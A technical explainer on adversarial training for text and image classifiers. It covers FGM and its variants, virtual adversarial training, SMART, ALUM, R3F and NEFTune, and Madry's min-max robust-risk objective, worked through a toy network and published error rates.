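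The same ε moves each token further in a short text than in a long one. An ε of 5, spread evenly over the 239 tokens of an average IMDB review, moves each token's embedding by 0.32. The figure is 1.12 for the 20 tokens of an average snippet from Rotten Tomatoes, another dataset of film reviews. Sachan and colleagues tuned ε separately for each dataset and chose 5 for IMDB reviews, which averaged 268 tokens in their version, and 1 for news items averaging 46. They also chose 1 for scientific abstracts averaging 153 tokens, so length was not the only factor.

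*TextAT* (2020) argues that each token should have its own perturbation limit because tokens have separate meanings. If each token's perturbation is limited to an L2 norm of ε, the best step normalises each token's gradient g_t separately, and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the gradient norms ‖g_t‖₂.

Suppose a text has two tokens with gradients (3, 4) and (0, 0.1). A shared budget of 0.5 moves the first token by about (0.30, 0.40) and the second by (0, 0.01), for a predicted rise in loss of 2.50. Separate budgets of 0.5 move the second token by (0, 0.5), and the predicted rise is 2.55. Token budgets thus restore some of the evenness of FGSM, because a token that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that strongly affects it. In return, no single token can receive the whole perturbation, so each stays closer to its original embedding.

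### Perturbing the embedding matrix instead

Many programmers use a shortcut that changes the method by perturbing the embedding matrix V instead of the embeddings of each text. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2020), in *A Brief Discussion on Adversarial Training*, gives a Keras version that adds the perturbation to V, runs an ordinary training step and then subtracts the perturbation. This avoids rebuilding the model to reach each text's embeddings. A PyTorch class in the GitHub thread *Help for adversarial learning with pytorch lighting* follows the same design.

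As Su Jianlin notes, all occurrences of a token then share one perturbation, even in different texts, so a perturbation that raises the loss on one text can lower it on another. Suppose a batch contains "great film", labelled positive, and a sarcastic "great plot", labelled negative. The toy network scores the second review 1.5, confidently misclassifying it as positive. Raising the loss on "great film" requires making "great" less positive, while raising the loss on "great plot" requires making it more positive.

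The second gradient is larger and outweighs the first. With ε = 0.5, the loss on "great plot" rises from 1.70 to 3.08, but the loss on "great film" falls from 0.22 to 0.15, so the perturbation is no longer adversarial for that review. This conflict cannot arise in the original method, where each text has its own perturbation.

The Keras code also computes a single gradient norm over the whole embedding matrix, so all the texts in a batch share one perturbation budget. If 32 texts had no words in common and equally strong gradients, each would get a perturbation of length ε/√32, or about 0.18ε. The perturbation size per text therefore depends on the batch size, and an ε from the 2016 paper cannot be reused directly. The code also omits embedding normalisation and trains on the perturbed loss alone.

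The code in the PyTorch forum question *Adversarial Training implementation in pytorch* makes the opposite mistake, and its perturbation is too large. It normalises the gradient of the embedding matrix row by row and multiplies each row by 5, so every word in the batch gets a perturbation of length 5. For a text with 100 different words, the total length could be 50 or more.

The shortcut may still work as a regulariser. Su Jianlin used it to fine-tune a Chinese version of BERT and reported accuracies of 62.46% and 57.66% on two classification tasks, compared with 60.29% and 56.58% on a public leaderboard. This is weak evidence, because the baselines came from other people's runs. Su warns that BERT's results can vary by several points between random initialisations, and advises readers who see no gain to retrain, which makes a lucky result more likely.

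### Results

Miyato and colleagues tested FGM on five datasets. The baseline used the same pre-training, dropout and normalisation but no perturbations.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Baseline error | Error with FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% |
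| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia topics) | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% |

On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, FGM made 295 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Random noise on the labelled examples lowered the error only to 7.20%, or about 48 fewer mistakes. Noise came closer to FGM on DBpedia, where it lowered the error to 0.85%, almost half of FGM's improvement. Virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels, did better than FGM on IMDB, with an error of 5.91%.

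Other teams found similar gains on IMDB with their own code. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, measured a drop in error from 7.05% to 6.12%, compared with 6.74% for random noise. Sachan and colleagues measured the smaller drop already mentioned. The DBpedia result is less secure, since Sato and colleagues saw the error fall only from 0.94% to 0.92%, though they had fewer resources for pre-training on that dataset.

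In Kurakin and colleagues' main ImageNet experiments, adversarial training instead lowered clean accuracy by a little under one percentage point. They suggest that adversarial training works as a regulariser, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset but hurts when it struggles to fit a large one. The learning curves on IMDB fit this account. Sachan and colleagues' classifier began to overfit after 5 passes through the data with ordinary training and after 10 with the adversarial loss, so FGM delayed overfitting but did not prevent it. Miyato and colleagues found that their classifier eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, because it saw perturbations only on labelled texts.

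FGM also changed the embeddings. Pre-training tends to place "good" and "bad" close together because both can describe the same nouns. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline, "bad" was the 3rd-nearest neighbour of "good". It was 6th with random noise and 19th with FGM. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from 4th in the baseline to 36th with FGM. According to the team, training pushes the two words apart because a small movement in the embeddings must not reverse a review's meaning.

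Ordinary training can also separate the embeddings of "good" and "bad". In Sachan and colleagues' model, "bad" was the ninth-nearest neighbour of "good" before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning without any perturbations moved it out of the nearest ten. The separation alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learnt from adversarial perturbations.

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", partly because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word. Later researchers returned to defence. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) perturb embeddings in a single step to protect classifiers against word substitutions.

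### Steering perturbations towards real words

Sato and colleagues wanted perturbations that people could read as word substitutions. When they looked for the word whose direction best matched an FGM perturbation, the matches made little sense. In one sentence, the perturbation of "practise" was closest in direction to "UNFORTUNETELY".

Their method allows movement only along the lines that lead from a word to other words. For each word k near the current one, they compute d_k, a vector of length 1 that points from the current embedding to that of word k. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

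r = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

The adversary then chooses the weights α with a single FGM step. The gradient for α_k is the dot product of d_k with the ordinary embedding gradient, so a word gets a large weight if moving towards it raises the loss quickly. Computing directions between all pairs of words would take too long, so the team used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word and updated the list during training. They set ε to 15, where ordinary FGM used 5, but the two values are not comparable because the new ε limits the weights α and not the perturbation.

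These weights measure how fast the loss rises as a word's embedding starts to move towards another word. The effect of completing the substitution also depends on how far away the other word is. In the toy network, the gradients for moving "great" in "great film" towards "plot", "film" and "awful" are 0.44, 0.43 and 0.41. The method therefore gives "plot" the largest weight, although replacing "great" with "plot" lowers the score only to −0.3, while replacing it with "awful" lowers it to −2.1.

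On most datasets, the restriction did not reduce the benefit of training, although Sato and colleagues had expected it to because the adversary has fewer options.

| Dataset | Baseline error | Error with FGM | Error with perturbations towards words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
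| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The IMDB difference is ten reviews out of 25,000, and on DBpedia the new method was worse than no perturbations. The improvements on Elec, Rotten Tomatoes and RCV1 are larger. The benefit came from combining several directions according to the gradient, because pointing at real words was not enough by itself. On IMDB, moving towards randomly chosen neighbours gave an error of 6.69%, and moving only towards the single best one gave 6.64%.

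The perturbations also became readable as word substitutions. In a positive review, the perturbation pointed from "better" towards "worse", and in a sentence with a grammatical error, it pointed from "practise" to the correct word, "play". But actually replacing either word could change the correct label, while the training loss still uses the original one.

Sato and colleagues produced an actual text by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the word that the perturbation pointed to. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier label it positive. They present such cases as typical examples and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often a perturbation still changes the label once it is converted to a real word.

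Their perturbations can still move every word in a text a little, whereas a readable attack would change only a few. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) therefore added a second restriction. Its method computes a perturbation, projects each word's part onto the best-aligned direction towards a nearby word, and drops the parts shorter than a threshold. Only the words with the largest perturbations then move, each towards one identifiable replacement.

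## Virtual adversarial training and smoothness penalties

FGM uses the gradient of the loss on the correct label, so it only works on labelled texts, and most text has no label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) removed this requirement by replacing the label with the model's own prediction. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the small perturbation that changes the prediction most, then trains the model so that its prediction changes less under that perturbation.

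### Measuring a change in the prediction

Let p be the model's class probabilities for the clean text and q its probabilities for the perturbed one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all classes k of p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the cross-entropy loss with p in place of the correct label, minus a term that does not depend on q. In the toy network, the FGM step with ε = 0.5 lowers the probability that "great film" is positive from 0.80 to 0.45, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.25.

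For each text, VAT adds a penalty equal to the largest KL divergence that any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε can cause. The training objective is then

(loss on labelled texts) + α · (average penalty on all texts),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty tends to be large for texts near the boundary between two classes, so training pushes the boundary away from them and into regions with few texts. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, show this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. The boundary at first cut through clusters of points, and VAT moved it away until points in the same cluster tended to get the same label.

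### Why the gradient vanishes

FGM's formula fails here because the gradient is zero before any perturbation, so FGM would divide zero by zero. For a two-class model, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score of the correct class is q − 1, where q is now that class's probability. For "great film" this is −0.20. The corresponding gradient of the KL divergence is q − p, which is zero before any perturbation because q and p are then equal. The same happens with any number of classes, because the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, and a smooth function has a zero gradient at its minimum.

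VAT therefore uses the next term in the expansion:

KL(r) ≈ KL(0) + ∇KL(0) · r + ½ rᵀHr = ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the divergence curves in each direction. Its eigenvectors are the directions that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalues are the amounts by which it stretches them. The worst perturbation of length ε points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and causes a divergence of about ½ε²λ₁.

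Power iteration finds this eigenvector by multiplying a random vector d by H and rescaling the result to length 1, as often as necessary. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the top eigenvector more than the rest, so d turns towards it. For an average IMDB review, H would have 3.7 billion entries, but the method needs only the product Hd. This is the rate at which the gradient changes as r moves along d, and a small step ξ is enough to estimate it:

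Hd ≈ (∇KL(ξd) − ∇KL(0)) / ξ = ∇KL(ξd) / ξ

Rescaling cancels the division by ξ. After one iteration, the perturbation is

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with g = ∇KL(ξd).

This is the FGM formula with a different gradient, taken slightly away from the original text.

Suppose the random start for "great film" is (0.5, 0.5) on each token. With ε = 0.5, VAT's perturbation is (0.316, −0.158) on each token, the exact opposite of the FGM step. This perturbation raises the probability of "positive" to 0.95, for a divergence of 0.14, while the opposite perturbation would give 0.25. The second-order formula gives 0.20 for both because its value is the same for r and −r. The sign depends on the random start, so in this network VAT picks the perturbation with the smaller divergence half the time.

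In a two-class model, H has at most one non-zero eigenvalue, so one iteration is enough. For small ε, the resulting perturbation lies on the same line as FGM's. With more classes, further iterations could help in principle. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Miyato and colleagues measured errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. They warn that other data and models may need more than one iteration.

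### One training step

```
for each batch of labelled and unlabelled texts:
    s       = embeddings of each text
    p       = constant(model(s; θ))
    d       = random vector of length 1
    g       = gradient of KL(p ‖ model(s + ξd; θ)) with respect to the perturbation
    r       = constant(ε · g / ‖g‖₂)
    penalty = KL(p ‖ model(s + r; θ))
    update θ to lower (loss on labelled texts) + α · penalty
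```

The algorithm in the 2017 paper omits ε from the line for r, though the paper's equation includes it. Treating p and r as constants improved accuracy in the 2015 experiments, where the derivative of r with respect to the weights was too unstable to be useful.

A training step takes up to three forward and three backward passes, compared with two of each for FGM. One backward pass finds r, and the other two compute the weight gradients of the label loss and the penalty. For small ε, the penalty's strength depends only on α · ε², so Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε.

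### Results on text

Miyato and colleagues tested VAT on word embeddings in the same 2016 experiments as FGM. The table gives error rates.

| Dataset | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | FGM | VAT | FGM and VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |
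| Rotten Tomatoes | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

On IMDB, random noise on the labelled and unlabelled reviews lowered the error to 6.78%, or 152 fewer mistakes than the baseline. VAT made 370 fewer, so more than half of its improvement comes from the search for an adversarial direction. VAT's advantage over FGM is much smaller, even on datasets with hundreds of thousands of unlabelled texts.

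On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT did worse than training without perturbations. The team attributes this to the dataset having few labelled sentences, and very short ones, so that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text and training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

The form of the penalty makes this plausible. For logistic regression, Miyato and colleagues derive an approximate penalty of

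½ · p(1 − p) · ε² · ‖w‖₂²,

which is L2 weight decay that fades as the model becomes confident. FGSM's penalty fades only when the model is confidently right, but this one also fades when it is confidently wrong. A model that gives every text the same prediction pays no penalty at all, and only the labelled examples discourage that solution. Adding the FGM loss, which uses the labels, brought the error down to 16.6%. Another possible cause is that the unlabelled texts were Amazon reviews and not snippets from Rotten Tomatoes.

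Sachan and colleagues later combined the ordinary loss, FGM, VAT and a penalty on uncertain predictions. This cut their IMDB error from 6.43% to 4.32%. Their unlabelled data included the test reviews, which makes the result hard to compare with the 5.91% above.

### SMART and ALUM

From 2019, researchers applied the same idea to transformers, networks that compute each token's representation from the tokens around it. *SMART* (Jiang, He et al., 2019) used it to fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers pre-trained to fill in missing words. Large models easily overfit small datasets during fine-tuning, and SMART uses two penalties to limit this.

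One is a smoothness penalty like VAT's, except that it sums the KL divergences in both directions, KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), and limits the perturbation's L∞ norm to ε = 10⁻⁵. The search starts from random noise and takes one gradient step, scaled so that the largest entry moves by 10⁻³, a hundred times ε. Clipping the result to the allowed range then sets every entry whose gradient is more than about 2% of the largest to ±ε, so the perturbation is close to an FGSM step on the KL divergence.

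SMART's other penalty discourages large updates by comparing the model's predictions on unperturbed inputs with those made with a running average of its earlier weights.

SMART raised the accuracy of the smaller BERT model from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. In both tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE only 2,500. The large gain on RTE is weak evidence that adversarial perturbations help, because accuracy was still 70.8% without the smoothness penalty. On MNLI, removing that penalty eliminated 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

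Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, brought the penalty into pre-training with ALUM. ALUM uses VAT's objective, with α = 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. In pre-training, the model's own prediction is a better target than the label because a missing word often has several good replacements. For example, if the original sentence was "the film was great", "good" would also fit.

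The team trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps, then with ALUM for another 500,000. They also trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long. SQuAD is a question-answering test, and its F1 score measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Pre-training | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
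| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
| ALUM for the last 500,000 of 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

Extra computation alone thus explains almost half of the gain on SQuAD 1.1, but ALUM still scores higher. ALUM also helped RoBERTa, which had already trained on far more text. A further 100,000 steps with ALUM raised the larger RoBERTa model's MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, while further ordinary pre-training raised it only to 90.3%.

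The larger RoBERTa model improved from 49.7% to 57.0% on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. SMART reached 57.1% on the same test through fine-tuning alone, so a gain this large did not require adversarial pre-training.

### Random noise in place of the search

Neither SMART nor ALUM came with a random-noise control. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, supplied a comparison with R3F, which keeps SMART's two-way KL penalty but replaces the search with a random vector z:

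loss(x) + λ · [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)], with q computed at x + z

Each entry of z comes from a normal or uniform distribution with a scale of 10⁻⁵. The team counted a backward pass as two forward passes and estimated that a training step takes as much compute as 4 forward passes for R3F, 6 for SMART and 3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

With the larger RoBERTa model, R3F matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI and scored 97.0% on SST-2, a film-review task, against SMART's 96.9%. On RTE, R3F reached only about 88.5%, compared with SMART's 92.0%. The R3F scores are the best of ten runs, while the SMART scores are published figures. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART on three tasks, and R3F had the higher median and maximum over ten runs. But R3F drops SMART's penalty on large updates as well as replacing its adversarial search with noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

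The result is surprising given how weak a noise penalty should be. The search penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, whereas noise of length ε in n dimensions penalises the average eigenvalue:

| Perturbation of length ε | Approximate penalty |
|---|---|
| Worst direction | ½ε² · λ₁ |
| Random direction, on average | ½ε² · (sum of eigenvalues) / n |

In a two-class model the sum equals λ₁, so the penalty from noise is the same but n times weaker. For an average IMDB review, n is 61,184. A larger weight could make up for this in principle, but a single random vector gives an unreliable estimate of the average.

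Miyato and colleagues tested whether that unreliability explains VAT's advantage on images. On MNIST, noise did worse than VAT even after they tuned the weight of the noise penalty and averaged the gradients from nine random vectors at each update. The gap was largest when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits, the error was 6.81% with noise and 1.36% with VAT, but with all 60,000 it was 0.84% and 0.64%.

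SMART's penalty should likewise be much stronger than R3F's. In the larger RoBERTa model, the embeddings of a 50-token text contain 51,200 numbers. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly over them, the perturbation SMART finds causes a KL divergence tens of thousands of times larger than random noise of the same scale does. Since R3F did about as well on most tasks, its benefit may not come from the noise. Both methods compare two runs of a network that uses dropout. If the runs switch off different units, dropout will change the outputs far more than perturbations of 10⁻⁵ will, and the penalty mainly trains the model to give consistent outputs under dropout. Training with the noise set to zero would test this.

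A similar doubt applies to ALUM, because its published algorithm multiplies the raw KL gradient by 10⁻³, whereas SMART rescales the gradient first. The raw gradient is tiny when the perturbation is near zero, and in the toy network the step would change the random starting vector by only about 0.1%. Unless ALUM's code rescales the gradient, its perturbations could be little more than random noise.

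*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also drops the KL penalty and trains generative models directly on noisy embeddings. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, it draws every entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where α now sets the noise level. The noise for the whole text then has a typical length of α/√3, or 2.9 for α = 5. The method needs no extra passes through the network.

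"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.79% of the time when it was trained without noise, and 64.69% when noise was added to its embeddings during training. On three other instruction datasets, the gains were between 7 and 10 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

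The noisy models also wrote longer answers, which such judges tend to prefer, though Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the gains. They attribute the gains to less overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Because the baseline in these comparisons is ordinary fine-tuning, NEFTune's gains do not show that noise can replace a search for adversarial perturbations.

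Random and adversarial noise both remain in use. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds random noise while training a model to find company names, dates and sums of money in financial text. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies FGSM steps to the embeddings, with ε = 10⁻⁴, while fine-tuning a small subset of a model's weights. In its tests, an L∞ budget worked better than an L1 or L2 budget.

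## Madry et al.'s min-max objective

FGSM, FGM and virtual adversarial training each came with its own training loss. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started from the property that a robust network should have and wrote it as one objective:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. ρ(θ) is the robust risk, the average loss when an adversary makes the loss on every input as large as it can. Minimizing ρ(θ) over θ is a min-max, or saddle-point, problem.

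### Reading the objective

The allowed set S contains every perturbation the adversary may use. It is chosen before the training method and determines which attacks the network should withstand. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose L∞ balls, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, whose pixels run from 0 to 255. For text, S is usually an L2 ball, and the embeddings X replace x.

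The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss with the weights fixed. In the toy network, FGM solves it exactly because the score is linear. When the perturbation's Frobenius norm is limited to 0.5, the highest loss is 0.79 on "great film" (positive) and 0.47 on "awful film" (negative).

The expectation, E, averages these highest losses over the data distribution. If the data consisted of only the two reviews, equally common, the robust risk would be 0.63 and the ordinary risk 0.17. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each example. The shortcut of perturbing the embedding matrix puts the maximum outside the average over a batch, so all the texts in the batch share one perturbation. With the same limit for each text, a shared perturbation can never cause a higher average loss than separate ones.

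The outer minimisation is the search for weights that make the robust risk small. Changing the toy network's weights from (2, −1) to (2, −0.4) lowers the worst loss on "great film" to 0.55 and raises that on "awful film" to 0.58. The robust risk falls from 0.63 to 0.56, and no perturbation within the limit can now make the network misclassify either review.

### Earlier forms

In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing between statistical procedures by minimising the maximum risk, according to the entry *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008). His 1950 book connected such decisions with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wald's worst case ranged over the unknown facts that a statistician tries to estimate, not over perturbations of an input.

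Robust optimisation, a later field, looks for solutions that still work under the worst data in a given "uncertainty set". Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied it to neural networks. One of their examples is linear regression, which fits weights w to a data matrix A and a vector of targets b. If an adversary may add any matrix Δ with a Frobenius norm of at most γ to A, then

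max over Δ of ‖(A + Δ)w − b‖₂ = ‖Aw − b‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂

The perturbation can lengthen the error vector by at most γ‖w‖₂, and it reaches this maximum by pushing every prediction further in the direction of its existing error. Training against the worst-case perturbation is therefore the same as adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector.

Deep networks have no such formula, so Shaham and colleagues alternated one gradient step on the perturbation with one on the weights. On MNIST, their L∞ version raised clean accuracy from 99.09% to 99.33%. It also correctly classified 79.96% of a set of adversarial digits, all of which the original network had misclassified. This was a fairly easy test, because the team had made those digits to fool the original network, not the retrained one.

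Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, published nearly the same objective at about the same time, also with a one-step search. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linearised inner problem for a whole family of norms, which includes FGSM and FGM. Putting the solution back into the objective turns the training loss into approximately

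loss(x) + ε · (dual norm of the input gradient),

so these methods all penalise large input gradients. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) likewise explains adversarial training as a penalty on gradients.

Madry and colleagues credited the three 2015 papers with the first explicit min-max formulations for adversarial examples, but criticised their weak methods for the inner maximisation. They replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, and presented evidence that it finds good maxima. They also treated the objective as a security guarantee and studied how large a network must be to achieve a low robust risk. When trained against PGD, their smallest MNIST networks gave every digit the same label, although networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10,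 making the network's layers ten times wider reduced the training loss under PGD from 1.11 to 0.0218.

### Earlier methods as inner solvers

Any procedure that returns a perturbation in S is an attempt at the inner maximisation. The earlier methods differ in the norm they use, the number of gradient steps and the starting point.

| Method | Norm that the budget limits | Gradient steps | Starting point |
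|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | any | none | random point in S |
| FGSM | L∞ | one, of size ε | original input |
| FGSM with a random start | L∞ | one | random point near the input |
| FGM | L2 | one, of length ε | original input |
| PGD | any (L∞ in the 2017 experiments) | several, each followed by a return to S | random point in S |

Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS method fits the min-max objective less neatly because it searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

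PGD could not improve on a single step in the toy network, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the input is perturbed, so PGD can reach a higher loss by recomputing the gradient at each step. None of the methods can exceed the true maximum loss, so training with any of them minimises an estimate of the robust risk that is either correct or too low.

### Mixed losses and virtual adversarial training

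Under the pure min-max objective, the network trains only on perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues instead weighted the clean loss by α and the adversarial loss by 1 − α. This mixed loss is easier to make small because the clean loss is never higher than the worst-case loss. With α = 0.5, the toy network's original weights give "great film" a mixed loss of 0.50, which looks acceptable even though the network misclassifies the perturbed review.

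If the inner search is exact, the mixed loss still limits the robust risk. Losses are never negative, so when the average mixed loss is m, the robust risk is at most m / (1 − α), which is 2m for α = 0.5. Miyato and colleagues' FGM objective adds the two losses without halving them, so under the same condition the sum itself is an upper limit on the robust risk.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) differs even more from the min-max objective because its inner maximisation does not use the correct label. If a model is confidently wrong and its predictions barely change under perturbation, its worst-case loss is therefore high, but its VAT penalty is almost zero.

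The size of the VAT penalty also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in accuracy. In a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, a perturbation must cause a KL divergence of at least 0.19 to change the answer. If the probability is 0.51, a divergence of 0.0002 is enough. The same applies to the penalty in Liu and colleagues' ALUM.

### What a low robust risk guarantees

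Madry et al. state that a network whose robust risk has nearly vanished is perfectly robust to the allowed attacks. Cross-entropy loss makes this guarantee more exact, because a loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) means that the correct class has a probability above 0.5, more than all other classes combined. If the highest loss over all allowed perturbations of an input is below ln 2, the model therefore classifies every perturbed version correctly.

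A loss above ln 2 means a wrong answer when there are two classes, but not necessarily when there are more. For example, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each has a loss of 0.92 but still picks the correct class. The threshold is therefore conservative, and some inputs with a loss above it are safe.

The robust risk is an average, so it can only limit how many inputs are vulnerable. Call an input vulnerable if some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer, and let v be the share of such inputs. Each one has a highest loss of at least ln 2, and no input has a negative loss, so the average is at least v · ln 2. Rearranging gives

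v ≤ ρ / ln 2,

which is a case of Markov's inequality. A robust risk of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of inputs are vulnerable, and a risk of 0.01 lowers the limit to 1.4%. Above 0.693 the inequality says nothing, because the limit passes 100%.

The limit is often far from the true share of vulnerable inputs. After the change of weights, the toy network has a robust risk of 0.56, which gives a limit of 81%, although neither review is vulnerable. You also can't tell from the inequality which inputs are vulnerable, because that depends only on each input's own highest loss.

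The guarantee holds only under three conditions:

- ρ uses the true maximum on each input, and not the loss that some attack happened to reach.
- ρ is an average over the data distribution, and not over the training sample.
- S contains everything that the real adversary can do.

Madry et al.'s results for their wide CIFAR-10 network show how much the first two conditions matter. The third column applies the inequality to the training loss as if both held.

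| Attack used in training | Training loss under that attack | Implied limit on vulnerable inputs | Test accuracy under the same attack | Test accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00557 | 0.8% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 0.0218 | 3.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

### The true maximum

The network trained on FGSM examples failed because FGSM did not find the harmful perturbations. Too little data was not the cause, since the network also withstood FGSM on new images. PGD fooled it on every test image, so the network's true robust risk on those images is at least 0.693, over a hundred times the training loss.

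In ordinary testing, the average loss on held-out data is as likely to be too high as too low. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that a loss measured with an attack can only underestimate the true risk. They call the size of this underestimate the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

To look for such gaps, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It measures the loss with a small random pattern added to the image, then with the same pattern subtracted, and uses the difference to update the image. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10% under theirs, and that of an ImageNet defence fell from 75% to 0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%. This is good evidence for PGD training, but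 it does not prove that no stronger attack exists.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that an attack is weak. According to Mądry and colleagues, Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.7. But an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey. Since the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, no classifier can label much more than a tenth of these grey images correctly.

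The guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on the highest loss, but an attack gives only a lower bound. Certification methods obtain an upper bound by replacing the inner maximisation with an easier problem whose optimal value is never below the true maximum. If that value is below ln 2, it is a certificate for the input, meaning a proof that no perturbation in S changes the model's prediction.

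### The data distribution

The network trained against PGD failed for a different reason. It classified 100% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 50.0% of the test images under the same seven-step attack. Each of these test errors has a loss of at least ln 2, so the average loss on attacked test images was at least 0.35, or 16 times the training loss. Widening the network had cut the training loss fiftyfold, but had raised test accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

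Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training widens this gap. Ordinary deep networks usually improve or hold steady on test data as training continues. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but after a certain point the loss on attacked test images rises. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassified under L∞ attacks.

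| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. Cutting the rate more gradually did not stop the error from rising later, and it made the lowest error higher. L2 attacks produced the same pattern, with smaller increases on the datasets other than ImageNet.

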